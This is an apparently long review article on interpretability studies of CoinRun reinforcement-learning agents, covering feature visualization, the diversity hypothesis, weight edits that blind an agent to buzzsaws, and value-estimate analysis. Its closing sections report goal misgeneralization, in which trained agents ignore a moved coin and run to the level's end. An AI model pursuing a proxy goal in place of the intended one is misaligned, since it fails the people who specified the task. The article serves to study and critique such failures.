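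Filan then used gradient ascent to find frames with a high predicted reward. The resulting images had predicted rewards of about 200 to 1,200, although the game never gives a reward above 10. They showed sharp, high-contrast shapes that turned from pink to cyan between the first frame and the second. A plain pink frame followed by a plain cyan one did not get a high prediction, so the colours alone were not the cause. When Filan scrambled the pixels, the predictions fell to between 2 and 18, which showed that the arrangement mattered a great deal, but he could not tell what it represented.

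Starting from a real frame was somewhat more informative. A fuzzy patch grew around the character and coin as the prediction rose from about 10 to 50 after 8 steps and to 1,401 after 128. Since the character is always in the centre of the image, Filan repeated this with the character and coin moved to one side, and the patch moved with them. The region around them clearly affects the network's prediction, but the images did not show how. When he edited frames by hand so that the character jumped up to a coin above it, the average predicted reward was only 0.15.

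The networks predicted substantial rewards even for pure noise. The main network predicted an average reward of 7.3 for two unrelated noise images. A second network, which had trained for longer and had a lower error on ordinary play, predicted an average of 40.1 for the same images. A low error on game images therefore does little to prevent huge outputs on other images, which fits the explanation for the clouds in CoinRun agents.

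### Choosing examples from real play

The replacement method never leaves the range of images that the game produces. It works as follows:

1. Sample a few thousand frames from the agent's play, as for the value display.
2. Run each frame through the network and record the activations in layer 2b.
3. Use NMF to summarize the 32 channels by a smaller number of features.
4. For each feature, find the frames and positions where it is strongest, with a limit on how often the same position can appear.
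5. Cut out the piece of the frame at each of those positions, show the pieces side by side, and have a person write a label.

Step 3 factorizes the activations themselves, whereas the features in the value display came from factorizing each activation's contribution to the value estimate.

The researchers show 16 features found this way. One responds to coins, one to buzzsaws, and one to the character or an enemy moving right. Most of the others respond to parts of the scenery, such as the left end of a platform, the right end of a platform, a step, the edge of a box, or a long wall facing left. A few labels are less definite. One reads "velocity info or left edge of screen", and another ends in a question mark.

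Such and colleagues had also selected image patches in this way, partly to check an earlier observation. While watching a Seaquest agent's activations during play, they had noticed a neuron that seemed to respond to submarines. The patches that activated it most strongly did contain submarines.

### Fixing the position on the screen

A feature can detect different things in different parts of the image, and the list of its strongest examples can hide this. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, but in a CoinRun image the character is always in the centre and the velocity squares are always in the upper left corner. If coins never appear in that corner, a coin channel can also carry information about velocity there, because the later fully connected layers can treat each position differently.

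To find such cases, the researchers searched the sampled frames for the one in which the feature was strongest at each grid position, and cut out the piece of the frame at that position. They limited how many pieces could come from one frame, so that no single frame would fill the picture. Then they put every piece back in its original place to form a composite the size of the screen, and made pieces with a weak response transparent.

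The left half of the coin feature's composite is mostly transparent because the coin is always to the character's right and so never appears there. However, white squares stand out in the upper left corner. The feature also responds strongly when the horizontal velocity square is white, which means the character is moving right at full speed.

The meaning of credit in the value display therefore depends on where in the image it appears. Credit for the coin feature in the right half may well reflect a coin, but in the upper left corner it reflects the character's speed. Adding up the feature's contributions over the whole image mixes the two.

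### The problem with extreme examples

The lead researcher later pointed out that because the method shows only the strongest examples, an object can appear in most of them even if it has little weight in the feature. He cited a feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All the examples chosen for it contain buzzsaws, but during ordinary play it often responds to platforms without buzzsaws.

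Suppose a feature responds with a strength of 10 to the end of a bare platform and 13 if a buzzsaw is there too. A few thousand frames with about 1,000 positions each yield several million responses, and the display shows only the strongest few. These would all contain a buzzsaw, although the buzzsaw accounts for less than a quarter of the response. A viewer who called this a buzzsaw feature would mistake its responses to bare platforms for signs of hazards, even in levels that have none.

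The 2020 study raises the same general concern, that methods restricted to realistic images may not separate what causes a response from what occurs alongside it. Showing examples from the whole range of responses would help, since bare platforms would then appear among the examples with moderate responses. It would help less in separating the coin from the end wall, because the two nearly always occur together in ordinary levels.

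### The diversity hypothesis

The easily named features were in layer 2b, which represents objects and their positions. The level generator varies these, but not the game's handful of drawings or its few fixed rules. The layers before and after 2b were much harder to interpret.

From this they formed the diversity hypothesis, the conjecture that interpretable features arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. The argument for "only if" is that without diversity, a network can memorize the situations it has seen and gains nothing from features that work in new ones, and memorized features are unlikely to make sense to people. The researchers do not claim that "if" holds strictly, because a feature must also be useful for the task. They expect it to hold often, because they think a lack of diversity is usually what prevents a network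 from generalizing.

An agent trained on a fixed set of 100 levels produced a value estimate that rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that its network had memorized how many steps remained. The features it used for this mainly detected irrelevant background objects.

They then trained networks on 100 to 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels, and measured how many of 10,000 sampled unseen levels each network completed. Two of the researchers independently rated eight features per network on whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its contributions to the value estimate made sense. The table gives the two networks' average performance on unseen levels, and the average and range of the four ratings.

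| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed over 99% of their own training levels, so a lack of skill on familiar levels does not explain the trend. The increase in interpretable features is also much larger than the disagreement between raters, which is considerable. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

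The ratings track generalization less closely than the endpoints suggest. From 100 to 1,000 training levels, success on unseen levels rises by 11 points while the ratings do not improve. From 10,000 to 30,000, success rises by about 1 point and the ratings rise by 17. With so few networks, these differences could easily be noise.

### How strong the evidence is

The researchers admit two flaws. They hid the number of levels from the raters, but a rater could partly guess it because a smooth value curve is a sign of memorization. They also stopped rating features once the trend seemed clear, because the work is tedious, and this can make a trend look stronger than it is. They call the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

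The scoring is also flawed because raters marked a feature down if it gave weight to background objects, reasoning that the background should not matter. A network that has memorized its levels may use the background to identify the level. A feature that detects one particular background shape could therefore be easy to understand and still get a low rating. This means the ratings partly measure memorization, and some of their correlation with performance on unseen levels comes from the scoring rule.

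The experiment also changes diversity at only one level of abstraction, the layout of objects. The hypothesis predicts more specifically that diverse drawings should produce interpretable features in the early layers, and that diverse rules should do so in the later ones. The version with random sprites was a step towards testing the first prediction, and it did not make the gradient-ascent images any clearer. The researchers suggest that diversity may matter only to the extent that the task requires the network to deal with it. A network can often ignore the details of a random sprite and look for a simple cue that all sprites share. This is plausible, but it weakens the hypothesis unless somebody can determine in advance how much diversity a task requires, because any failure could otherwise be blamed on the wrong kind of diversity.

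Nobody seems to have published a replication of the interpretability ratings. The link between the number of training levels and generalization has stronger support. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern for other games, including a version of Capture the Flag. As the number of training levels rose from 1 to 10,000, agents did better on new levels and tended to do slightly worse on the ones they had trained on. That study did not examine the agents' features. A useful replication of the CoinRun result would use outside raters who see no value curves and fix the number of ratings in advance. It could also include networks that generalize well despite training on few levels, to separate the effect of diversity from that of generalization.

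### Generating whole sequences of play

The agent in the 2020 study had no memory, so a single image could contain everything that affects a feature. Most feature visualization does not suit agents with memory. *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a set of slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, presented by Lee Sharkey, describes this difficulty for a recurrent CoinRun agent, whose internal state carries over from one step to the next. Such an agent coordinates its actions over time and can also store information in the game itself, for instance by where it moves the character. Gradients cannot pass through ordinary game software, and an unrealistic image destroys any information stored in the game.

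To solve this, they trained a neural network, the simulator, to imitate the game. A short list of numbers, the code, determines how a sequence of frames begins. The simulator draws a frame, the unchanged agent picks an action, and the simulator draws the next frame in response. The whole loop is differentiable, so gradient ascent can adjust the code until the sequence has some desired property. The search covers only sequences that the simulator can produce, which should look like real play. Such and colleagues had suggested a similar restriction for single Atari frames.

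Chiswick and colleagues used the value estimate as one of their targets. They searched for sequences in which it stayed high or low throughout, and for sequences in which it rose or fell between the first half and the second. A sequence with a sharp fall would show which events lower the estimate, without researchers having to wait for those events in normal play.

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished write-up, appears to describe the same project. Sequences that maximized single neurons in the agent's internal state were mostly hard to interpret. Directions that combine many neurons, found with principal component analysis, looked more meaningful. The researchers also traced a jump over a buzzsaw back to the buzzsaw's pixels and to a "buzzsaw" direction in the agent's state. When they replaced that direction with the one for boxes, which are safe to land on, the agent jumped onto buzzsaws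 much more often.

The draft still has placeholders where the statistics should be, so these findings are little more than anecdotes. The researchers also had to make the game's backgrounds black to keep the simulator's task manageable, and its sequences sometimes continued after the character had reached the coin. If the simulator learns only from ordinary levels, it will probably keep drawing coins beside end walls, so a high-value sequence cannot show whether the network responds to the coin or the wall.

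### Grouping game states

Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, looked for meaning in groups of game states instead of single features. They studied the Procgen games CoinRun, Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper. They gave a standard PPO agent an extra module that reduces the network's features for each frame to a point in two dimensions and assigns the point to one of eight clusters. In Ninja, where the character jumps between ledges towards a mushroom at the far right, one cluster contains moments when the character is about to jump to a higher ledge, and another contains its final approach to the mushroom.

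Fifteen people watched clips from Jumper, FruitBot and Ninja, grouped by cluster, and rated whether each group showed a consistent skill, whether it matched a given description, and whether the skills helped them understand the agent. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. For CoinRun, Zhang and colleagues only show an episode and report similar observations to those for Ninja. The study did not compare the clusters with randomly grouped clips, and people who have just read a description may be inclined to agree with it.

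The results are also weaker evidence about ordinary agents than they seem, because the module trains together with the agent, makes the clusters denser, and feeds the cluster's number back into the policy. Zhang and colleagues found no clear clusters when they plotted the features of a plain PPO agent with a standard method. The agents trained on the full range of easy levels, which should favour interpretable features according to the diversity hypothesis. But the study does not test that hypothesis, because it has no agents trained on fewer levels for comparison.

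In Ninja, the agent switched to the "approach the mushroom" cluster when the right-hand wall came into view, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode, the wall was visible but the mushroom was not, and the agent stayed in that cluster while going back and forth on a ledge for a long time. The label describes what normally happens in the cluster, but the network seems to have identified the situation by the wall. The buzzsaw-or-platform feature has the same problem, because people named it after the most striking object present. The mistake in Ninja matters more for the question of value because the mushroom gives the reward.

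### Five agents trained on ten levels

In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained five agents on only 10 CoinRun levels, which is much closer to the conditions in which the diversity hypothesis predicts that features will be hard to interpret. One agent used deep Q-learning and another used PPO. The other three also received curiosity rewards for reaching states that were new or hard to predict, and one of these included a transformer. Pandev made heatmaps of the image regions that most affected each agent at five points in training.

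Pandev reports that the heatmaps for one curiosity-driven agent, ICM, gradually settled on platform edges and collectible objects, while those for the deep Q-learning agent remained scattered. Pandev concludes that curiosity leads to better-structured attention and richer internal representations.

The diversity hypothesis predicts features that are neither clear nor general for all five. With 100 levels, the smallest number in the 2020 test, raters judged only about 20% of features interpretable, and the network relied on background objects. An agent trained on 10 levels has even less need to learn what a coin or a platform looks like in general.

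If the ICM agent had learned features for platforms and collectibles, it would be a counterexample to the "only if" half of the hypothesis. The heatmaps cannot establish that it did, because a bright patch on the edge of a platform is equally consistent with a memorized cue, such as "jump at this particular ledge". Testing the agent on unseen levels would be the simplest way to distinguish the two, but Pandev reports no such results. The agents also trained for only 1 million steps, compared with about 2 billion in the 2020 study, so some of them may not have learned much, even about the levels they trained on.

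The numerical results are also inconclusive. The ICM agent's heatmaps covered 37.6% of the image and the deep Q-learning agent's covered 28.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the ICM agent's as focused and the deep Q-learning agent's as diffuse. The scores for how well the agents organize their representations come from a separate network that Pandev trained on the frames each agent had seen, so they depend on where the agents went in the game and don't measure the agents' own features. Explanations of this kind are often subjective and hard to prove wrong, as Atrey and colleagues found for saliency maps in general. Training the same five agents on 10,000 levels, and having people rate the features of both sets of agents without knowing which was which, would test the hypothesis.

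## Editing the weights to blind the agent to hazards

Frames from ordinary play can suggest that a feature detects buzzsaws but can't confirm it, so in 2020, researchers tested two of their feature labels by experiment. In one copy of the network, they edited the weights by hand so that later layers could no longer read the buzzsaw feature. In another, they did the same to the feature for enemies moving left. The agent without the buzzsaw feature died on buzzsaws about 34 times as often as the original, with no measurable change in its deaths from enemies.

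### Projecting out a direction

At each position of its grid, layer 2b outputs 32 numbers, one per channel, which together form a vector $a$. A feature is a direction $v$ in the same 32-dimensional space, which the researchers had already found by factorizing the contributions to the value estimate. To remove a feature, they built the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Multiplying a vector by $P$ subtracts the part that points along $v$ and keeps the rest.

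Two channels are enough to show this. With $v = (3, 4)$, the squared length is $9 + 16 = 25$, so

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix removes the feature itself, giving $(1.92 - 1.92,\; -1.44 + 1.44) = (0, 0)$. It leaves the vector $(4, -3)$, which is at right angles to $v$, unchanged, giving $(2.56 + 1.44,\; -1.92 - 1.08) = (4, -3)$. Activations in this layer are never negative, so $(4, -3)$ could not occur there by itself. The sum of the two vectors, $(7, 1)$, could occur, and the matrix turns it into $(4, -3)$.

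One could apply $P$ as an extra step each time the network runs. That would be an activation edit, the kind that other researchers later used on a maze-solving network. The CoinRun researchers instead built $P$ permanently into the weights of the next convolutional layer, 3a. This layer's filters cover 5 by 5 positions, and for each of these 25 positions there is a 32 by 32 matrix $K$ that converts incoming channels into outgoing ones. The researchers replaced every $K$ with $PK$. Since $P$ is symmetric,

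$$(PK)^\top a = K^\top (P a)$$

so the new weights do to $a$ exactly what the old ones would have done to $a$ with the feature removed.

Most of the features were close to a single channel, so the edit nearly amounts to deleting that channel. If $v$ has only one nonzero entry, $P$ is the identity matrix with that channel's diagonal entry set to zero, and multiplying by it zeroes one row in each of the 25 matrices. This removes 800 weights, or about 0.2% of the roughly 360,000 in the network. A direction slightly off a single channel, such as $(0.1, 1)$, gives almost the same result. In that case, $P$ keeps 99% of the first channel and 1% of the second, with a little mixing between them.

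There is a pooling step between layers 2b and 3a, so the edit removes the direction from the pooled activations. Because pooling treats each channel separately, removing a single channel before or after pooling gives the same result. The order would matter if the direction combined several channels.

### What killed the edited agents

Each model played 10,000 levels, and the researchers sorted the failures by the object the character hit. They also ran the original network on a version of the game where buzzsaws were invisible but still deadly. The totals in the last column are simple sums.

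| Model | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.73% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 13.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% | 6.09% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 32.35% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature raised buzzsaw deaths from 37 to 1,276. Deaths from right-moving enemies went from 12 to 8, but counts this small easily vary by that much through luck. (A level also ends at the first death, so a level lost to a buzzsaw cannot be lost to an enemy later on. This probably explains part of the low enemy figures in the last row.)

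The other edit raised deaths from left-moving enemies from 16 to 469, and those from right-moving enemies from 12 to 97. The second increase is much too large to be luck. The researchers comment only that moving enemies can change direction, which suggests that the agent walks or jumps towards a left-moving enemy the network cannot detect, and the enemy then turns around. The network can now detect the enemy, since the feature for right-moving enemies is intact, but the agent is already too close or in mid-air. The collision then counts as one with a right-moving enemy, although the agent made its mistake while the enemy was moving left.

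This seems likely, given that enemies pace back and forth. The deleted channel may also have responded weakly to right-moving enemies. Testing on levels where enemies only walk right would distinguish the two explanations, because there should be no extra deaths there if the first is correct. The article reports neither this test nor one with invisible enemies, so it is unknown how close the second edit came to full blindness.

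The edits might have increased deaths only because any damage of this size makes the agent clumsy. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision network, makes the case for checking this. It compares each ablation (the removal of a component) with random changes of the same size in the same place, unrelated to what the component computed. The CoinRun article reports no random edits, but its two edits serve as controls for each other. Both delete about one channel from the same layer, and each mainly increases deaths from the hazard in its label. General clumsiness would have increased deaths from every hazard.

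The researchers report results for only two directions out of 32 dimensions. Deleting some of the other channels individually might also have sent the agent into buzzsaws. The test supports the claim that this feature helps the agent avoid buzzsaws, but it does not establish that the feature is the network's only buzzsaw detector, and the last row of the table is strong evidence that it isn't.

### Why the blindness was incomplete

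When the buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent died on them in 32.20% of levels. This is roughly what complete blindness would look like. Relative to the original agent's 0.37%, the edit produced

$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} \approx 0.39$$

or 39% of the full effect. The exact figure depends a little on the way of counting. A level with three fatal buzzsaws counts once, just like a level with one. If fatal collisions happened at a constant random rate, the ratio between the two models' rates would be about 35%. Neither figure means that the edited agent misses four buzzsaws in ten, because an agent that fails to detect a buzzsaw often jumps over it anyway.

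The researchers briefly tried repeating the procedure to blind the agent further, but they could not get past about 50% blindness by their measure without harming its other abilities. They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the feature they found.

Making a buzzsaw invisible removes its pixels but leaves the scenery around it, so the 32.20% already includes any help the agent gets from the surroundings. The edited agent does much better than that, and the difference must come from the buzzsaw's pixels. The researchers had also removed the connections that skip layers from the network's original design, so everything layer 3a receives about a buzzsaw comes through layer 2b. After the edit, that information must come through layer 2b's other channels.

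One candidate is the feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", which the researchers list separately from the buzzsaw feature. If a feature like this carries much of the remaining information, the 50% limit makes sense, because deleting the feature would also remove information about platforms. Nobody has tested this explanation.

When detectors are redundant, a feature can also have a large contribution even though removing it has little or no effect, and the contributions alone are not enough to detect this. Suppose two channels, $a$ and $b$, both respond to buzzsaws, and a later layer computes the danger as $\min(a + b, 1)$. With a buzzsaw in view, both channels are at 1 and the danger is 1. Integrated gradients gives each channel a contribution of 0.5, since the output rises during the first half of the path and is flat after that. Yet deleting either channel changes nothing, because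 the other keeps the danger at 1.

A related effect in language models could mislead in the same direction. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, which passes information between words, another attention layer partly compensated by increasing its own effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this kind of self-repair: some later units were already counteracting the removed part, and they stop doing so when it is deleted. In either case, part of the behaviour survives, and the experiment underestimates the removed part's importance.

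In the CoinRun network, any such compensation would have to happen in layer 3a or later, because the edit doesn't change how earlier layers, including 2b, respond to a given image. One could test for compensation by running the same buzzsaw frames through the original and edited networks and checking whether any channels in the later layers become more active after the edit. But compensation would require some remaining signal from the buzzsaw, so the researchers' conclusion stands whether or not it occurs.

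### What the deaths reveal about the value estimate

The researchers chose the two features for their contributions to the value estimate, but they scored the edits by the agent's deaths, which depend on the actor. The edited weights are in a layer that feeds both the actor and the critic. The deaths therefore show that a direction chosen for its effect on the value estimate also matters for choosing actions, although the two outputs could in principle have relied on different channels.

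However, deaths cannot confirm the sign or size of a value contribution, because the value output plays no part in choosing actions. If the signs of the final value weights were flipped, buzzsaws would raise the critic's value estimate instead of lowering it, but the agent would play exactly as before and the same edit would still produce 12.76%.

If the attributions are right, the edited network should overestimate the value in front of buzzsaws. In the earlier example, a buzzsaw lowers the value estimate from 0.86 to 0.77. If the critic can no longer detect the buzzsaw, its estimate should stay near 0.86, even though the true value falls because the edited agent is more likely to die. Over whole levels, the agent's success rate drops from 99.3% to 87.0%, but the critic was trained to predict the old agent's results and now also misses some signs of danger.

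One could check this without playing a single new level:

1. Collect frames with and without buzzsaws from the original agent's play.
2. Run the same frames through both networks. (Letting each agent produce its own frames would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of reaching different places.)
3. Compare the change in the estimate on each frame with the buzzsaw feature's total contribution on that frame.

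The value estimate should rise mostly on frames where the feature contributed negatively, and barely move on frames without a buzzsaw. Where redundant detectors exist, it should rise by less than expected from the feature's contribution. This comparison can be made with public material, because the researchers released the weights of the edited models and made attribution displays for their other models like the one for the original. The article gives no figures for the value output of either edited model.

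The article also does not report an edit of the coin feature, which would be more relevant to where value comes from. Hazards carry no separate penalty, so blinding an agent to them reveals little about the reward the network predicts at the end of the level. Counting failures would not reveal much about a coin edit either, because an agent that cannot detect coins but keeps running to the right would usually bump into the coin and finish the level as before.

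The value estimate could be much more informative, because removing the coin feature separates the coin from the wall inside the network, even though the two always appear together on the screen. The two hypothetical networks described earlier give the same estimates on ordinary levels, but one adds $+1$ for the coin and $+1$ for the wall, while the other adds $+3$ and $-1$. After the coin feature is removed, the first network still adds 1 point at the end of the level, while the second subtracts 1.

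In practice, the result would be harder to interpret because the coin feature also responds to the velocity square in the upper left corner. An edit to a convolutional layer's weights applies everywhere in the image, so deleting the feature would also remove some information about speed. This could change both the value estimate and the agent's play for reasons unrelated to coins. Restricting the deletion to the right half of the grid would largely avoid this, but would require editing activations instead of weights.

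### Can an edit improve an agent?

Both edits made the agent worse, and the researchers list as an open question whether editing can also improve a model. The projection method is poorly suited to this because it can only delete features. Deleting a feature helps only if the feature does more harm than good, and training tends to weaken such features. For example, the buzzsaw feature sometimes wrongly activates on the character, but removing it to prevent this error makes the agent fail another 12% of its levels. Weight edits also cannot give this network the memory it would need to avoid a hidden buzzsaw.

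Nobody seems to have published a later weight edit of a CoinRun agent. The closest attempt to correct such an agent used more training. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about agents that pursue the wrong goal, used an algorithm called ACE to continue training an agent on changed levels without access to the rewards there. ACE produced two hypotheses about the true reward function, and a person could choose between them by looking at images.

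Weight edits have improved agents in other settings. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the weights of two failing game agents to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, as plain text and asked it to repair them in a single reply. One agent had to drive a car out of a valley by swinging back and forth, but always pushed right. The best edit changed 1.5% of its weights and raised its success rate from 0% to 100% over 1,024 episodes. The other agent had to land a spacecraft, but hovered until time ran out. The best edit to this agent changed 19.2% of its weights and raised its rate of successful landings from 0% to 85.6%.

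Kundu calls these edits "grafted controllers, not repairs". In the car agent, the language model turned one hidden unit into a detector of the car's direction of motion and made it override everything else, so the car always pushed in the direction it was already moving. In the landing agent, it rebuilt a well-known hand-written controller inside the network and cut off the units that training had produced. The edits show that changing weights can improve performance, but they made most of what the networks had learned irrelevant. The experiments provide no evidence about value estimates, because the critic was a separate network that Kundu neither saved nor showed to the language model.

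Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, kept more of what their network had learned. Their robot was supposed to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl, but it let go of the cube too early. A more explicit instruction helped, so they calculated how it changed the network's activations and built that change into the weights. The edit raised successes with the original instruction from 27 to 106 out of 128, while a random edit of the same size made no difference. They suggest that weight edits work best when there is already an input that produces the right behaviour to copy from.

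Such an input would be easy to make for one of the CoinRun errors by painting over the background shape that the network mistook for a coin. If that removes the error, the difference in activations between the two frames would show what to subtract. Subtracting it without also weakening the network's response to real coins would be the hard part.

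## What the value estimate follows when the coin is moved

To find out whether the coin or the end wall raises a network's value estimate, researchers built CoinRun levels with the coin somewhere else. Their agents mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. The critic's estimate was high there with or without a coin in view, and a coin made no measurable difference at any other stage. They also found that the actor would run straight through a wall where the critic's estimate was highest, and concluded that the two parts had learned different goals, which is harder to defend than the result about the coin.

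### Agents that run past the coin

The project began at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, where the group set out to produce a kind of failure that people had mostly discussed in theory. The blog post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) described the first results (jbkjr is Jack Koch's username). A year later, Langosco and colleagues published a paper with more controlled experiments, including some on mazes and on a game with keys and chests.

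They call this failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what earned it reward in training. If an agent instead dies or gets stuck on new levels, they call that a failure of capability.

The CoinRun agents were trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 Procgen levels at the hard setting, with the coin always at the right-hand end. In the test levels, the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They sometimes collected it because it lay in their path. Several training runs with different random seeds produced the same behaviour.

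jbkjr and Langosco also ran the 2020 study's published network on these levels, and it behaved the same way. So the network whose coin feature usually raises the value estimate runs past coins too. Perhaps its critic responds to coins and its actor does not, or perhaps neither responds to a coin that is out of its usual place.

Whether an agent "pursues" anything can be a matter of taste, so the 2022 paper offers a formal definition. It asks which of two explanations makes the agent's path $\tau$ more probable, and requires that

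$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left side averages over agents that seek various possible goals, and the right side averages over simple reflex rules. If the left side is larger and the agent still earns little reward, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. On a 20 by 20 grid, the researchers calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it happened to meet a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the judgment for CoinRun is based on watching the agents play.

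### How few moved coins it takes

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced how often agents missed it and ran to the end. Adam Shimi, a reader of the blog post, put the drop at a factor of three. Moving the coin in a larger share of levels reduced these misses further. Shimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as that share grew, which the post does not explain.

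A small calculation suggests why moving the coin in 2% of training levels can matter so much. Suppose an agent that always runs right misses a moved coin half the time. It then loses 1% of the reward it could get, whereas it would lose nothing if the coin were never moved. This incentive to go to the coin is weak, but nothing offsets it, because going to the coin also works in the other 98% of levels.

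Even an agent that ignores coins will hit some by accident. To measure how many, the researchers made the coin invisible and counted how often the agent would have collected it. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level misgeneralized slightly less often than this baseline predicts, so a visible coin has some effect on their behavior, and saying they ignore it is a slight simplification. They may occasionally go for the coin. A coin in an unfamiliar place might also confuse them and make them die or get stuck more often, which would lower the misgeneralization count because it only includes agents that reach the end. The paper does not separate these explanations.

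### The 2020 tools on moved-coin levels

An agent can run past the coin even if its critic assigns the coin a high value, because the agent does not use the value output to choose actions. jbkjr and Langosco tested for this by applying the 2020 study's tools to levels with moved coins.

The analysis began with the attribution display. The coin contributed positively to the value estimate in an example from the 2020 study's public interface, but generally did not on the moved-coin levels.

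jbkjr and Langosco also repeated the search for features. The 2020 study had found one clear coin feature, but the new search found several features whose strongest examples contained many coins, some with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive" and suggested that the network detects coins in a way that depends on the surroundings, so that a coin in a new place no longer activates one dedicated feature.

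Finally, they plotted the value estimate over one complete episode. It rose most when the agent was about to reach the far wall. They thought it "plausible though not certain" that the estimate also responded to the coin. They considered the plot their clearest result, but it covers only one episode. The agent must also have missed the coin in that episode, since collecting it ends the level. If the agent had gone for the coin, the estimate might have risen on the way, but the agent would never have reached the wall.

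### Hilton's objections

Jacob Hilton, the lead researcher of the 2020 study, replied in a comment under the post. He did not dispute the behavioural result and agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had doubts about the use of the tools.

The published network was trained on the original CoinRun, but the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the velocity squares, so the network faced two changes at once. The missing squares could easily matter because the 2020 coin feature also responds to a white velocity square. The feature's activations would change on Procgen levels even with the coin in its usual place.

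The post does not make clear whether the displays came from the published network or from one the group trained itself. If the group trained its own, the missing squares would be harmless, but the displays from before and after the change would show two different networks.

Hilton also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the moved-coin levels both to select features and to compute their contributions. The factorization keeps only the few features that account for most of the attribution. If the coin's contribution falls from 3 points to 1 when the coin moves, for example, the coin may be dropped and its remaining point counted in the unexplained residual. The display then shows nothing for the coin, although the coin still raises the estimate. Hilton suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their contributions on the moved-coin levels.

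Hilton also asked what would cause any real drop in the coin feature's contribution. A feature's contribution is its activation times its average gradient, so an activation of 2 and an average gradient of 1.5 give a contribution of 3. This falls to 1.5 if the activation halves, which would mean the network has trouble recognizing a coin in a new place. It also falls to 1.5 if the average gradient halves, which would mean the network recognizes the coin as well as before but later layers give it less weight in the value estimate. Hilton guessed that both were happening and said it would be worth checking.

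This would be fairly easy to check in the 2020 network. Layer 2b works on such small patches of the image that a wall more than about 12 pixels from the centre of a patch cannot affect the activation there. One could copy a coin and the ground around it to two places in a level, one where the end wall is just in view and one far from the wall. The coin feature would be equally active in both places, so any difference in its contribution would have to come from later layers.

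Hilton's warning about extreme examples also applies to the mixed features, so these features may give coins little weight. Together, his objections leave the attribution and feature results too weak to support a conclusion about the critic. The value curve uses no features, so the objections don't apply to it if it came from one of the group's own agents, but a single episode is weak evidence.

### Value estimates with and without a coin

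Langosco and colleagues (2022) took a simpler approach that needs no features. They collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the critic's average value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the presence of a coin made no significant difference at any stage.

This is a mistake only if an accurate critic would output something different. The true value depends on the agent's own policy, so a coin adds to it only if this agent is likely to collect the coin. The table shows what the true value would be for an agent that nearly always runs right, on levels where the coin can be anywhere.

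| Stage of the level | Coin in view? | True value for this agent | The critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | Yes | Close to the full reward | High |
| End | No | Close to zero, since any coin is behind it | About as high |
| Earlier | Yes | Depends on whether the coin lies in its path | Lower |
| Earlier | No | Depends on whether it will run into a coin later | About as low |

In the images from the end of the level, the estimate is clearly wrong because it stays high when there is nothing left to collect. The images from earlier stages are weaker evidence of an error. This agent runs past many coins, so a coin in the middle of a level adds less to the true value than one might expect, and a critic that does not respond to it may be nearly right by accident. An agent that reliably went for coins would be a better test of those stages.

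The 950 images suggest a network that adds nothing for the coin and 2 points for the wall, or for something else at the end of the level. Neither of the hypothetical networks in the earlier example of collinearity fits these images, because both add points for the coin.

A small effect could have gone unnoticed, however. Suppose the images fell into six equal groups of about 160, and the estimates within each group had a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two group averages would then have a 95% margin of error of

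$$1.96 \times 10 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{160} + \tfrac{1}{160}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

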